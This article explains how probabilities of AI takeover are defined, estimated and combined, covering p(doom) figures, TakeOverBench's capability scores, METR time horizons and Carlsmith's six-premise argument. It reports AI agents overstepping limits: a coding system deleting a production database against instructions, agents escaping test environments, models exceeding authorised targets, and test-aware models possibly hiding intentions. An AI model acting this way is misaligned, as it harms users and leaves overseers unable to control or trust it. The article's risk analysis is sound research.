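# Estimates of the probability of AI takeover: how they are made, combined and tested

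## What an estimate of AI takeover is an estimate of

AI takeover is an outcome in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain decisive power over the world's future and humans cannot take it back. It has never happened, so nobody can work out its probability from past cases, as an insurer does for house fires. AI researchers, forecasters and members of the public have still estimated it, and their estimates range from almost 0% to almost 100%. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about where AI is heading, and partly because they are estimating the probability of different events by different dates.

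People informally call such a number p(doom), the probability of doom. The term was used mostly among AI researchers until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team there, backed him. Hubinger wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed his figure with an estimate of 10% to 20% for human extinction from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, and one of 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly". The three figures aren't directly comparable, because a permanent tyranny with everyone still alive would presumably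 count toward Amodei's but would not count toward Hubinger's.

### Five outcomes under one name

At least five outcomes pass for doom, and a person can think one of them likely and another nearly impossible.

| Outcome | Who holds power afterwards | Does anyone have to die? |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems that seized it | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI systems, or institutions that no longer need people | No |
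| Human extinction | No humans remain to hold any | Everyone |
| Global catastrophe | Anyone | At least 10% of people, within five years |
| Humans seizing power with AI | A small group of people | No |

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales notes that most writers put much more effort into arguing that AI systems might gain vast power than into showing that humans would lose theirs. He thinks the second claim needs its own argument. Power in this literature usually means "power-to", which is whatever helps an agent reach a wide range of goals, such as money, energy or control of a technology. One party can gain it at no cost to anyone else, as when a researcher who cures cancer grows rich while other people grow healthier. "Power-over" is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not, and where it is illegitimate, one side's gain is the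 other side's loss. A quick case for takeover is that AI systems seek power-to, so humans must lose out. Bales shows that this is invalid because it treats power-to as win-lose, which is a feature of illegitimate power-over.

Bales sorts the better arguments by what people would lose. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over humans. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build decent daily lives. Disenfranchisement, the closest of these to what most writers mean by takeover, means that humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. If AI systems are to disenfranchise people by controlling them, they probably need goals that reach far into the future and require enormous resources, and force has to serve them better than trade. They may also have to be strong enough to control people but not so strong that human labour is useless to them and human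 resistance harmless. Bales also describes routes that don't involve direct control, such as AI systems taking scarce resources or reshaping the world in ways that leave less room for people. He concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and he considers the case for expecting that speculative. Someone who gives 60% to AI systems becoming hugely powerful therefore still has to estimate how likely such systems would be to disempower people before they have an estimate of takeover.

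Humans could lose power without any AI seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people in order to run. Wages have made up around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. If AI does the work more cheaply, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and what they want has less effect on what the economy produces. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to keep its citizens represented. Firms that drop close human oversight outcompete firms that keep it, and can spend their wealth on shaping policy and opinion. All of this could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its owner intended, so Kulveit and colleagues hold that solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers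 intend, would not be enough to prevent it.

They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but have less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford land, energy and food even as the economy booms. If relative disempowerment were permanent, humanity would lose the ability to direct resources to ends of its own choosing, so they count it as an existential catastrophe, a term that covers both human extinction and any permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Gradual disempowerment is hard to forecast because there may be no day on which anyone could say that it had happened.

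Humans might also use AI to seize power for themselves. Bales distinguishes this from AI takeover. Under his definition, humanity would remain enfranchised even if one person became dictator of the world, because a human would still be in control. The dictator's subjects might see little difference between this and AI takeover. A respondent asked about AI takeover should exclude this case, but one asked about existential catastrophe could reasonably include it if the regime looked permanent.

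Some forecasting questions ask about deaths rather than about who holds power. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist Ezra Karger explained that his team's forecasting tournament asked separately about extinction and about catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years. Observers could check a death toll, but it would not tell them whether AI had taken over. If terrorists used AI to design a pathogen that killed a billion people, that would be a global catastrophe without a takeover. AI could also take over without killing anyone, which would not count as a catastrophe under this definition.

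### Loss of control

Governments and AI companies tend to write about "loss of control", a phrase with no settled meaning. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared two prominent definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large panel of experts, required that there be no clear path to regaining control. In one real incident, an AI coding system wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. This arguably counts as loss of control under the European definition, which would make the probability 100%, whereas loss of control as the report defines it has not happened yet.

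The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has since reworded its definition to require that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". This still covers a wide range of futures. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same definition and notes that an irrecoverable loss need not end in extinction. The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a statement of research priorities, includes cases where people passively hand over control.

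Stix and colleagues graded loss-of-control scenarios by severity and persistence. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios, and judged 12 concrete enough to estimate their cost in dollars. Their three grades are deviation (easy to contain), bounded loss of control (containable, perhaps at great cost) and strict loss of control (maximal and permanent, as with extinction). The scheme is useful to emergency planners. It helps less with takeover, because they left out human disempowerment as too uncertain and used the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence, so the two axes measure the same thing.

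*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, control comes in levels and always belongs to a particular person or group, so one group can have it while another has lost it. Humans can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, because AI has disrupted the things they rely on. This definition suits the gradual route well, but it makes a poor forecasting question until someone specifies whose control must be lost and how much of it.

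### What the percentage means

A subjective probability is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone whose probability for an event is 10% would be indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning it if they blindly draw a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, 10 of them red. The comparison is strained for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the prize. Two people can hold different probabilities on the same evidence without either making a mistake in reasoning. But nobody can consistently think extinction through takeover more likely than takeover itself, or an event more likely by 2030 than by 2050.

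Such a number can express a worked-out view or almost no view at all. Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. The economist Tim Harford cites this remark in a sceptical column, *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). He also recalls the remedy of the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, which was to tie each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline.

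The deadline, or time horizon, can greatly change an estimate. Harford cites a project in which AI programs forecast the chance that AI kills about a billion people. They put it below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050, so the upper bound is ten times higher for the later date, with no change of opinion about AI. A horizon can also change when someone else reports the forecast. Hubinger's forecast covers the decade to 2036, but Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, restated it as a greater than 10% chance of destruction by 2030. If the danger were equal in every year, a 10% chance over the decade would come to a little over 4% by the end of 2030.

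### One belief, several headlines

A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that some other event happens, and an unconditional forecast is one given without that assumption. Axios reported that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it "without more robust alignment". Suppose two readers both put the probability of that loss at 90% if the condition is met, but one thinks the condition is 20% likely and the other 80%. Their unconditional probabilities of losing control this way are then 18% and 72%, and the difference comes entirely from how likely they think people are to build superintelligence without more robust alignment.

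The same arithmetic can produce very different headlines from a single person. In a forum exchange in 2026 Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. On what would follow, he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guessed that extinction would follow a takeover about 25% of the time. Multiplying gives the chance of both:

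P(takeover and extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction, given takeover) = 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09

A journalist could therefore accurately report Shlegeris's p(doom) as either 35% or 9%. Reporting a 9% chance of extinction within ten years would be wrong, because only the takeover has to happen in that window. Greenblatt allows up to 300 years after the takeover for the last human to die. The 9% also excludes extinction that AI might cause without a takeover.

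Greenblatt defines takeover narrowly. Misaligned AI systems must seize effectively all power, and power they acquire by trading with humans and largely keeping their side of the deals does not count. He then adds up the ways everyone might die if a takeover happens. He gives about 15% to the AI systems' own industrial growth, which could boil the oceans or strip the biosphere, about 4% to systems that actively want people dead, and about 5% to killing in the course of the takeover (assuming industrial growth has not already killed everyone). In the 75% of cases without extinction, he expects around 35% of people to die on average. The expected toll is therefore 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35%, or about half of everyone alive. Multiplying this by Shlegeris's 35% probability of takeover within ten years gives a third possible headline figure: on average, about 18% of people now living would die because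 of a takeover in that period.

The chance that an AI takeover would lead to human extinction depends mostly on whether AI systems in full command would have even a slight reason to keep humans alive. Greenblatt thinks they are about 85% likely to have such a motive, and that keeping humans alive would probably take less than a billionth of their eventual resources. A reader who replied to him accepted the structure of the argument but put the likelihood of such a motive at no more than 10% to 15%. Greenblatt agrees that everyone would die if the AI systems had no such motive, so the reader's figure implies at least roughly an 85% chance of extinction after a takeover. Shlegeris's 35% estimate for takeover would then imply about a 30% chance of extinction instead of 9%.

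### Medians and means

A group's answers can be summarized by their median or their mean, and the two can differ widely. Suppose five people give 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 72%. The median, the middle answer when they are sorted, is 5%. The mean, their sum divided by five, is 20%, which is much higher than three of the five answers. If the most worried person moves from 72% to 97%, the mean rises to 25% and the median doesn't change. Estimates of AI risk are often skewed in this way, with many low answers and a tail of high ones. In a 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, for example, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The choice between median and mean can matter as much as the choice of respondents, so a report that gives only "the average" omits important information.

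### Measuring machines or measuring opinions

A takeover benchmark is a regularly updated measure of how near or how likely AI takeover is. It can be based on tests of AI systems or on human judgements. TakeOverBench, a public tracker, uses tests of dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to extreme harm, such as breaking into computer networks. Scores on such tests give an idea of how near AI systems are to being able to take over, but they do not show how likely a takeover is, because that also depends on whether the systems would try and whether people could stop them.

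In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight worrying properties, including strategic deception and the ability to self-replicate, and found the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". They stress that this phrase describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. The grade is low mainly because the experiments were artificial, and none scored well on whether its results would carry over to real use. The grade also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which are well behind those of late 2026.

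Almost the only way to estimate how likely takeover is is to ask people, or programs that imitate their reasoning. The answers depend on who replies and on the outcome, deadline and condition in the question. A benchmark built on judgements can rise because more pessimistic people joined the panel, even if no AI system changed. One built on test scores can rise while everyone's estimate of takeover stays the same, if they had expected the progress.

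## TakeOverBench and the measurement of dangerous capabilities

On 22 January 2026 two campaign groups, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, launched TakeOverBench, a website that tracks how close AI systems are to being able to take over. PauseAI wants a temporary pause in training the most powerful systems until developers can build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The Existential Risk Observatory tries to lower existential risk by informing public debate. Neither group is neutral, and *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* (Otto, 2026) puts raising awareness first among the project's aims. The makers collect scores from public leaderboards and from the documents that AI companies publish with new models, and run no tests of their own. The project is open source, so outsiders can check most of what they did.

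TakeOverBench's makers began with a list of nine dangerous capabilities from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. They reviewed dozens of public benchmarks and matched the ones they thought most rigorous to these capabilities. They also wrote four takeover scenarios, listed the capabilities each would need, and showed how many months had passed since each score was last updated. The table gives the scores on TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* page in April 2026.

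| Capability | What it includes | Benchmark | Best score | Months since update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Finding and exploiting software flaws, evading detection | CyBench | 55% | 6 |
| Deception | Telling believable lies, keeping track of what to withhold | None | – | – |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing beliefs, getting people to do what they otherwise would not | MakeMeSay | 60% | 13 |
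| Political strategy | Modelling and planning to gain political influence | ForecastBench | 23% | 7 |
| Weapons acquisition (chemical) | Designing or helping to make chemical weapons | ChemBench | 66% | 13 |
| Weapons acquisition (biological) | Designing or helping to make biological weapons | Virology Capability Test | 48% | 4 |
| Long-horizon planning | Making plans with many steps and adapting them to obstacles | METR time horizon | 12% | 4 |
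| AI development | Building AI systems, or making their builders far more productive | MLE-bench | 61% | 4 |
| Situational awareness | Knowing that it is a model, and whether it is in training, testing or use | Situational Awareness Dataset | 85% | 4 |
| Self-proliferation | Breaking out, earning money, running other AI systems | RepliBench | 68% | 13 |

Deception has no benchmark. This is a serious gap because an AI system planning a takeover would presumably have to hide the plan. TakeOverBench still has nine scores because its makers split weapons acquisition into two.

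Shevlane and colleagues also designed their list to cover more than takeover. They were concerned with "extreme" risks, which can mean tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a model could be dangerous in their sense and still be far too weak to overpower humanity. They left out structural risks, which depend mostly on how AI interacts with the economy and politics, because testing a model reveals less about those. A site built on their list therefore can't detect gradual disempowerment.

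For most of the benchmarks, the percentage is the share of questions that the best recorded model answered correctly. These percentages aren't directly comparable across benchmarks, because a model can get 85% on one test and 23% on another either because it is better at the first skill or because the second test has harder questions.

### The collusion scenario

According to TakeOverBench, the four scenarios require between one and seven of the capabilities. A takeover with weapons of mass destruction needs seven, one by persuasion needs six, and one by self-improvement needs only AI development. In the fourth scenario, *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding*, AI systems in different roles coordinate until they jointly control enough to take over. This needs three capabilities, shown here with their April scores: long-horizon planning (12%), situational awareness (85%) and political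 strategy (23%).

TakeOverBench doesn't combine the three scores, and there is no good way to do it. The lowest score, 12%, would be the right summary if the weakest skill limited what the AI system could do overall. The average, 40%, would make sense if strength in one skill made up for weakness in another. The product, about 2%, would be meaningful only if each score were the probability of getting past an obstacle. Shevlane and colleagues point out that an AI system can sometimes get a missing skill from its user, from hired workers or from another AI system, so even a very low score might not rule out the scenario.

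Some of the benchmarks also correspond only loosely to the capabilities they are matched with. ForecastBench compares how well humans and AI systems forecast events. Shevlane and colleagues named success in forecasting competitions about world affairs as one sign of political strategy, but someone can be good at predicting which coalition will win and bad at building one. The 23% came from a version of GPT-5 that was given the crowd's forecast.

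The site doesn't cover collusion between AI systems against human interests, the behaviour that defines the scenario. Shevlane and colleagues list such collusion among the things to look for in alignment evaluations, which test a model's propensity to use its abilities harmfully. The scenario also depends on employers and governments having put AI systems in powerful positions.

TakeOverBench claims only that once AI systems have the listed capabilities, "takeover scenarios like this one become possible". It attaches no probability to this claim, but readers still can't apply it without knowing what score counts as having a capability.

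### METR's time horizon and the 40-hour mark

The lowest score on the site, the 12% for long-horizon planning, shows how much can depend on that choice. It comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, that the model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff pay skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and average their successful times (as a geometric mean). The AI system then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

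P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is one half.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often misread it as the time an AI system can work on its own. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon is more likely to succeed at some two-hour tasks than others, rather than having an even chance at each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and all are specified well enough for a program to score.

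Since a time horizon has no maximum, TakeOverBench's makers had to decide how many hours would count as 100%. At launch they chose eight, so a four-hour horizon scored 50%. Within hours, Thomas Kwa of METR commented under Otto's post that METR did not consider eight hours enough autonomy for takeover, and that its "working lower bound" was 40. The project member who had collected most of the data agreed that eight was somewhat arbitrary. A week after the launch, the makers raised the 100% mark to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, the Anthropic model behind the site's score, had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). It would have scored 60% on the old scale, and it scores 12% on the new one.

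The 40-hour figure is tentative. When another commenter asked whether METR had an official view on which horizons would make takeover possible, Kwa said that "working lower bound" was perhaps too strong. He called 40 hours an initial guess at a warning threshold for rogue replication, in which an AI system spreads copies of itself outside anyone's control, and for "10x uplift", a tenfold boost to work such as AI research. He did not know the exact reasoning behind it. He himself argued that people can't really start viable companies with plans that take only about a week of work. An AI system that managed the equivalent while evading detection would need to exploit advantages that humans lack and to have overcome weaknesses such as poor performance against adversaries. A score of 100% therefore marks roughly the point at which METR might start to worry about rogue replication and 10x uplift,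 two possible forerunners of takeover.

Anyone who reads a score of 12% as an eighth of the way to that point would also badly overestimate the time left, because time horizons have grown exponentially. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) notes that they doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At 12%, Opus 4.5 was about three doublings short of 40 hours, or a bit over 18 months at that pace. A model at 50% is only one doubling short.

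Doublings of the time horizon aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly increases between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

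The time horizon trend is more robust than any one score to errors in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in these times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.5's score could then be anywhere from about 5% to 28%.

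### Missing thresholds and stale scores

The main chart uses fitted curves to project benchmark scores into the future. One commenter on the launch post asked what the chart's percentages measured, and whether a benchmark projected to reach 100% within a year meant that the makers expected a takeover by then. "Does 100% mean a takeover? Not really," Otto replied, explaining that nobody knows what level of capability would make a takeover possible. Where they can, the makers mark human expert level on the individual benchmark charts. This is a reasonable reference point, but an AI system could take over without matching experts at everything, and it could also fail despite surpassing them at most things.

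Otto acknowledged the other gaps. Researchers have given the scenarios little serious study, so nobody has established that the listed capabilities would be sufficient for a takeover, or that all of them are necessary. Even if they had, they would still need to find the level at which each capability becomes dangerous, and then a benchmark that could measure it. The Existential Risk Observatory has begun a project on takeover scenarios with MIT FutureTech, a research group, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Until such work is done, the site can show that scores are rising, but not how much further they must rise to reach a dangerous level.

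Some of the scores are also old. TakeOverBench depends on other people to run the benchmarks, and Otto complained at launch that nobody had run RepliBench on a new model for almost a year. In April the best recorded scores for self-proliferation, persuasion and chemical weapons came from models more than a year old. These scores are better read as lower bounds on what newer models could do.

Delays in updating TakeOverBench made this worse. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its own page on 20 February, with a horizon that Cotra gives as about 12 hours, but in April the site still showed Opus 4.5. The newer model would have scored 30%. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (13% to 165% on the site's scale), because METR's suite has few tasks long enough to challenge such a model. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. Sixteen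 hours is 40% on the site's scale, so METR could not reliably measure horizons between that point and the supposed danger mark.

### Where the models stood in late 2026

On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". As the long tasks for testing models run out, people have turned to indirect estimates. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used a capability index kept by Anthropic to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that is a 50% horizon, these models would score 75% to 100% on TakeOverBench.

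Data from real work give a very different figure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often AI agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By rough interpolation, the agents succeeded half the time on tasks of around two hours, which would score about 5%. The blog post *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates the length of task that AI agents can complete with 80% reliability at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

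Part of the gap comes from how METR and OpenAI measure human time. METR hires people who are new to each task, and they take longer than a company's own experts would. The tasks also differ. METR's have clear success criteria, and METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole rather than a program scoring it. A takeover would be messier than either kind of work, with people trying to stop it, so OpenAI's figures are probably the better guide to what models can do outside a test. Those figures offer only limited reassurance, since success on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. Success also varied a lot with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs models for users.

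AI development matters more than the other capabilities on the site because it is the only one required for the self-improvement scenario, and because faster AI research would raise all the other scores. From August to October 2026, METR researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with high uncertainty, but were confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a less dramatic reading by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

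Outsiders can't settle this disagreement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic of runaway acceleration wrote that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra, who works at METR and is far more alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needs more concrete evidence. A benchmark score such as the 61% for AI development contributes little here, because the share of tests the model passes doesn't show how much AI speeds up research, which is the important question.

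### From capability to probability

Even if every score on TakeOverBench reached 100%, and its makers had set the 100% marks exactly where takeover becomes possible, the probability of takeover could still be very low or very high. Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, "*assuming* misuse and/or misalignment". This is a sensible rule for a cautious developer, but an estimate of the probability of takeover also has to include how likely misuse or misalignment is.

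In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report based on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) call capabilities sources of risk, as opposed to risks in themselves. Harm also depends on who uses a system, what it can reach and how well its targets defend themselves. A risk model has to describe a path from the capability to the harm and then put a probability on each step. For takeover, a minimal version would be

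P(takeover) = P(capable) × P(opportunity) × P(attempt) × P(defences fail)

with each probability conditional on the earlier steps having happened. (The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument for existential risk multiplies a longer chain of this kind.) Take two invented cases in which AI systems are certainly capable. If the other three probabilities are 50%, 10% and 5%, the chance of takeover is 0.25%. If they are 90%, 60% and 40%, it is about 22%. TakeOverBench would look identical in both.

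Opportunity depends on what people let AI systems do and how many they run, which can change quickly. According to OpenAI's figures, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. Running more agents with more access creates more chances for something to go wrong, even if the agents are no more capable.

Evaluators can't infer a model's propensity from its capability either. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that an obedient model can be dangerous when its user is malicious, and that a disobedient one can be harmless. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents escaped their test environments and entered outside computer systems without authorisation. These incidents are evidence about propensity that no capability score could have provided.

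After one of these incidents, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra, which is newer and more capable, never did. So on this measure the propensity to overstep fell even though capability rose. But the test covers one kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI ran it on its own models, and models increasingly notice when they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that this awareness could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release. It could also hide bad intentions, so a high score for situational awareness makes good behaviour on every other test less reassuring. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025)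 calls the science of measuring capabilities and propensities nascent.

Defences are hard to model because they change. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models represent one likely attack against one assumed state of defence, whereas real defenders patch their systems and real attackers change tactics. The risk also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt at takeover had a one in 10,000 chance of success and attempts were independent, 1,000 attempts would give a 10% chance that at least one succeeded, and 10,000 would give 63%. In practice, attempts would not be independent. An early failure might alert everyone and make later attempts much harder, or a flaw shared by every copy of a model might let many copies succeed at once.

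Risk modellers have made the most progress on cyberattacks. One method that Jackson and colleagues review breaks the risk into the number of attempts, the chance of completing each step, and the damage. It starts with historical data on attacks without AI, then uses experts' estimates of how much a given benchmark score should raise each number. One of the benchmarks is CyBench, which TakeOverBench also uses, so the same score can be an input to a risk model or be charted on its own. The method works fairly well because cyberattacks are frequent and security specialists share a standard catalogue of the steps attackers take. Loss of control has no such catalogue and no record of past cases.

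AI capabilities tend to rise together, so a system good enough to pass one step in a model of takeover is likely to be good enough for the next. Modellers usually treat the steps as independent, and multiplying their probabilities on that assumption would make the total too low. Leaving out scenarios also makes the total too low. Even if each of TakeOverBench's four scenarios had a correct probability, and the overlap between them were taken into account, the result would be only a lower bound on the risk of takeover, since AI systems might find a fifth way.

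The workshop participants wanted benchmarks made for specific risk scenarios. They also welcomed open-ended exercises such as the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which are closer to real conditions than a list of questions. Such tests could narrow the estimates for capability and perhaps for propensity, but they would not show how much power people will hand over to AI systems or how governments would respond to a failed takeover attempt. Modellers fill such gaps by asking experts, and sometimes language models playing experts. Jackson and colleagues think modellers rely on this judgement partly because evaluations don't yet measure what risk models require.

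## Arguments that multiply the steps to disempowerment

The four-step formula for P(takeover) uses decomposition, which estimates the probability of an event by multiplying the conditional probabilities of its steps. The multiplication rule is a theorem, so any dispute about the method is over whether people can estimate those probabilities and whether they have chosen the right steps.

### Carlsmith's six premises

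The best-known decomposition of AI takeover is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote for his employer, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems seeking power against their designers' intentions will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He focuses on what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to predict what they would gain from power over humans.

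His argument has six premises, and each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
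4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity (40%).
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. The first five premises alone give 5.4%, which is the figure closest to a probability of AI takeover.

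Carlsmith gives premise 3 only 40% because a system can be safe without being perfectly aligned, as long as it behaves well in the situations it will actually meet. He thinks that training hard against any visible power-seeking might help a lot. He expects smaller accidents first, which would give people a chance to respond, so premise 4 could fail. On premise 5, he points out that $1 trillion is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from the disempowerment of everyone. But by the time things get that far, people have already failed to correct the problem several times.

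He called the result "highly-unstable". His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind, and using low or high values for every premise gave a range from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the premises. Even if he had become certain of the first two premises, the product would have risen only to 9.9%, so he probably also thought the later ones were more likely than before.

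Open Philanthropy invited other researchers to review the report, and twelve of them gave an overall probability. The lowest was 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, and the highest was "above 77%", from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about AI takeover. The highest is almost four million times the lowest. The median was about 3%. All twelve had read the same report and were estimating roughly the same outcome by the same date, so differences in definition and deadline, which make most p(doom) figures hard to compare, can explain very little of this spread.

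The estimates for individual premises do show where the reviewers disagree. Thorstad gave 0.1% to premise 3 and 0.5% to premise 5. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose overall figure was 65%, gave 95% to premise 5 because he doubted that there would be useful warnings or that civilisation would respond well to them. The philosopher David Wallace thought APS systems were only 10% likely by 2070. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave only 50% to premise 6 because he thought AI systems that escaped correction would probably have values only subtly different from ours, and perhaps better ones.

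### The superforecasters' review

Superforecasters are generalists with a documented record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have a group of them review Carlsmith's report. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts, answered the questions alone. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where they could challenge one another and where other superforecasters could join in, and it reopened them for a final round in May 2023. The group's figure for each question is the median of everyone's last forecast. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

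| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
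| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall probability | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their 2023 figures imply a 42% chance that all three hold, twice his 21%. They were far more optimistic about the last three, whose probabilities multiply to 0.5% for them and 25% for him. His probability for premise 5 is eight times theirs, and his probabilities for premises 4 and 6 are each about two and a half times theirs. The main disagreement is therefore about whether people would still contain AI systems that had already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage, which the superforecasters thought 95% likely.

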